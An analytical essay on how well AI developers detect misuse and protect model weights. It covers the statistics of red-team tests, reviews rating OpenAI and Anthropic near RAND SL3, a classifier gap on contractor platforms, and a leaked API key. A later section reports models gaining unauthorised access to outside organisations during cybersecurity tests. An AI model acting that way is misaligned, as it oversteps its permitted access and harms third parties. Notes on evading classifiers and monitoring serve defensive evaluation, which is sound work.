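The speed of a developer's response to misuse is measured in two parts. The first is the time from the first misuse until the developer notices it, and the second is the time from then until the misuse stops. Developers have more control over the second figure, which usually sounds better.

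Cases found in real traffic show that monitoring works at least sometimes. But Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic's September threat report describes particular campaigns in detail but gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. Even with totals, a rise could mean either more misuse or better detection.

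A developer can reduce this ambiguity by planting invented cases of misuse in its traffic without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 40 of 50 planted cases, their detection rate is about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 90 per cent. If they also found 20 real cases in the same period, the estimated total is 25. That estimate is probably too low, because real misuse may be better hidden than the invented cases.

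### Why a pass on one objective is almost no evidence about the other

If testers try 300 times to jailbreak a hosted model and fail every time, they still haven't tested the storage that holds the weights, because they only sent requests to the model. Likewise, a team that spends six months failing to steal a dummy weight file may never send the model a harmful request.

The two objectives overlap slightly, because a developer that has lost track of which platforms run its classifiers may also have lost track of copies of its weights. That is a good reason to inspect the weight storage, but only the inspection can show whether anything is wrong there.

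A single score for both objectives would hide which one a company is failing to meet. A company with excellent classifiers and badly protected weights could get the same score as one with weak classifiers and well-protected weights, even though the two need different fixes.

### How much a clean test result proves

If each attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 300 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

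Attackers can try more than once, so a one per cent success rate per attempt understates the risk. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Test attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attempts at that rate | In 1,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
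| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The figures in the table are worst cases, not forecasts. They show how much protection the test has established, and the actual protection may be much greater. For example, the true success rate after 300 failures could be zero.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that are rarely quite true. The attempts have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 300. The testers have to be as capable as the real attackers, who may also learn from each failure. The system has to stay the same after the test, because a new model or a new way to access it can make the old result irrelevant.

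Testers also have to recognise when an attempt succeeds. In the comparison by Timm and colleagues, automated grading missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. At that miss rate, a true success rate of up to about 1.3 per cent would be plausible after 300 apparent failures, instead of up to 1 per cent.

A developer can run 300 jailbreak attempts in an afternoon, but a serious campaign to steal the weights takes a skilled team months. If three such campaigns all fail, a success rate of up to 63 per cent is still plausible by the same calculation. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent would take 59 failed campaigns, more than any developer will pay for.

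SL3 is less demanding than that, because RAND asks only that the system can "likely" stop the attackers. If "likely" means more than half the time, five failed campaigns in a row would be enough, but even five is a lot. Anyone judging weight security therefore has to rely much more on inspecting each defence and checking whether a single mistake could defeat several of them.

### Why quiet theft is harder still to measure

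A successful jailbreak normally leaves a record on the developer's servers. If the developer keeps its logs, it can search them again a year later with a better classifier. When a thief runs a stolen copy, the developer gets no such record, and the theft itself may have left only a little unusual network traffic, which the thief had good reason to disguise.

A year with no detected theft is weak evidence that the weights are secure unless the developer knows how likely it is to notice a theft. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that somebody stole the weights this year at 10 per cent. If the developer would notice only 30 per cent of thefts, detecting nothing lowers that chance to about 7 per cent. If it would notice 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

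Drills with a dummy file are the best way to estimate that detection rate. Like planted misuse cases, they probably overestimate it, because a state's best hackers are quieter than a hired team. A developer can't work out a failure rate from the real attempts it caught, because nobody knows how many there have been in total.

### The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

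Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious objection, because an outsider can't count the copies of the weights, read the access logs or watch the security team respond to a drill. With only a company's published controls, its past incidents and whatever former employees are willing to say, it's hard to see how anyone could reliably tell a company at SL3 from one slightly below it.

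The objection doesn't imply that the companies are safer than the reviews suggest, because a reviewer without access may overlook either a good defence or a forgotten copy of the weights. An earlier article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also judged the security of frontier AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3, but this adds little confidence if both assessments relied on similar public information.

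The more important finding is that neither company can reliably stop a capable state. This is easier to accept for Anthropic because the company agrees. Anthropic also doesn't promise to stop sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop, so "just below SL3" is a fair description of what it promises. Faisal quotes no similar admission from OpenAI.

Anthropic could answer most of its own objection by giving RAND or another reviewer internal access. The reviewer would only need to publish a verdict for each type of attacker, such as "likely to stop crime syndicates, but not a senior engineer", and could leave out anything useful to a thief.

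Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the isolation, supply-chain controls and access limits needed for stronger security could slow the development of new models. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

None of this is evidence about how easily customers can misuse either company's models, although Faisal describes the RAND scale as measuring protection against "theft, tampering or exploitation".

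### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's contractor case is almost the reverse. It didn't involve model weights, and the classifiers worked, but they weren't running on one group of platforms.

Contractors on these platforms help train the models by talking to them and rating their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic deployed its first models with biological classifiers, until April 2026. It covered the 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap.

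Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations and weren't limited to rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic says that screening at many of the companies that employed them could not have stopped even the less capable of the two kinds of weapon-maker it plans for. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these companies, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. (Red-teamers try to get harmful answers on purpose, to find weaknesses.)

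Anthropic had no classifier logs, so it reviewed the transcripts it still had. It instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same systems | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| All others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

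Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That is decent evidence against widespread, open misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. A misuser would have the best cover in red-teaming, where everybody asks for dangerous things, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found no misuse in those 30, but at 95 per cent confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 transcripts could have contained it. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days. The reliability of the search also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed.

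Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. It has since raised that report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Someone had to send a test request through the contractors' platforms to find this mistake, because even the most thorough jailbreak tests of the public product could not have revealed it.

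The company also said that the discovery made it more likely that other similar gaps existed. thezvi thinks this is the right concern, and adds that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for an outside review of the risk reports, had not asked for one in August.

### The API key

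The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got their API key through a flaw in the same platforms. The key worked for several weeks, including two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, during which the model ran without the blocking biological classifiers.

Anthropic's 90-minute response was fast, but the company learned about the problem from an outside tip. It had missed the problem for several weeks and might have missed it for much longer without the tip. Those weeks are better evidence of how well Anthropic's monitoring worked than the 90 minutes after the tip.

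thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. The blogger agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and would worry much more about distillation.

Nobody took any weights in either contractor incident, and the API key did not give access to customers' data or Anthropic's core network. A review of weight confidentiality could therefore have correctly given Anthropic full marks for the whole eleven months.

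### Models that reached real systems during tests

Some failures in 2026 were neither theft nor misuse. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

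Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a wider search then identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added more cases, some involving US government websites. The company said these were much less severe and had minimal real-world impact.

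Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and no customer was trying to harm the organisations affected. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributes the incidents to avoidable human mistakes in setting up the tests. The incidents are still evidence about detection, because Anthropic found its July cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. To judge the risk of such incidents, a reviewer needs evidence about how models behave and whether test environments contain them, as well as the evidence for the two security objectives.

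### Sorting an incident

The questions below identify which objectives an incident violated. If more than one answer is yes, the developer should investigate each failure separately.

1. **Does anyone have a copy of the weights without the developer's permission?** If so, weight confidentiality has failed, even if the person never runs the model. If the developer can't tell, it should keep investigating and not record a pass.
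2. **Did someone use a model under the developer's control to cause serious harm?** If so, safe use has failed, whether the person had a legitimate account or a stolen key.
3. **Was a safeguard missing, or did the wrong person have access, without any known harm?** If so, a control for safe use has failed. The developer has to search the traffic to find out whether anyone took advantage, as Anthropic did after both contractor incidents.
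4. **Did someone collect the model's answers to train another model?** That is distillation, which on its own breaks neither objective.
5. **Did the model do something harmful that nobody had asked for?** If so, and if the other answers are all no, the incident breaks neither objective. The developer should look for the cause in the model's behaviour and in the environment where it was running.
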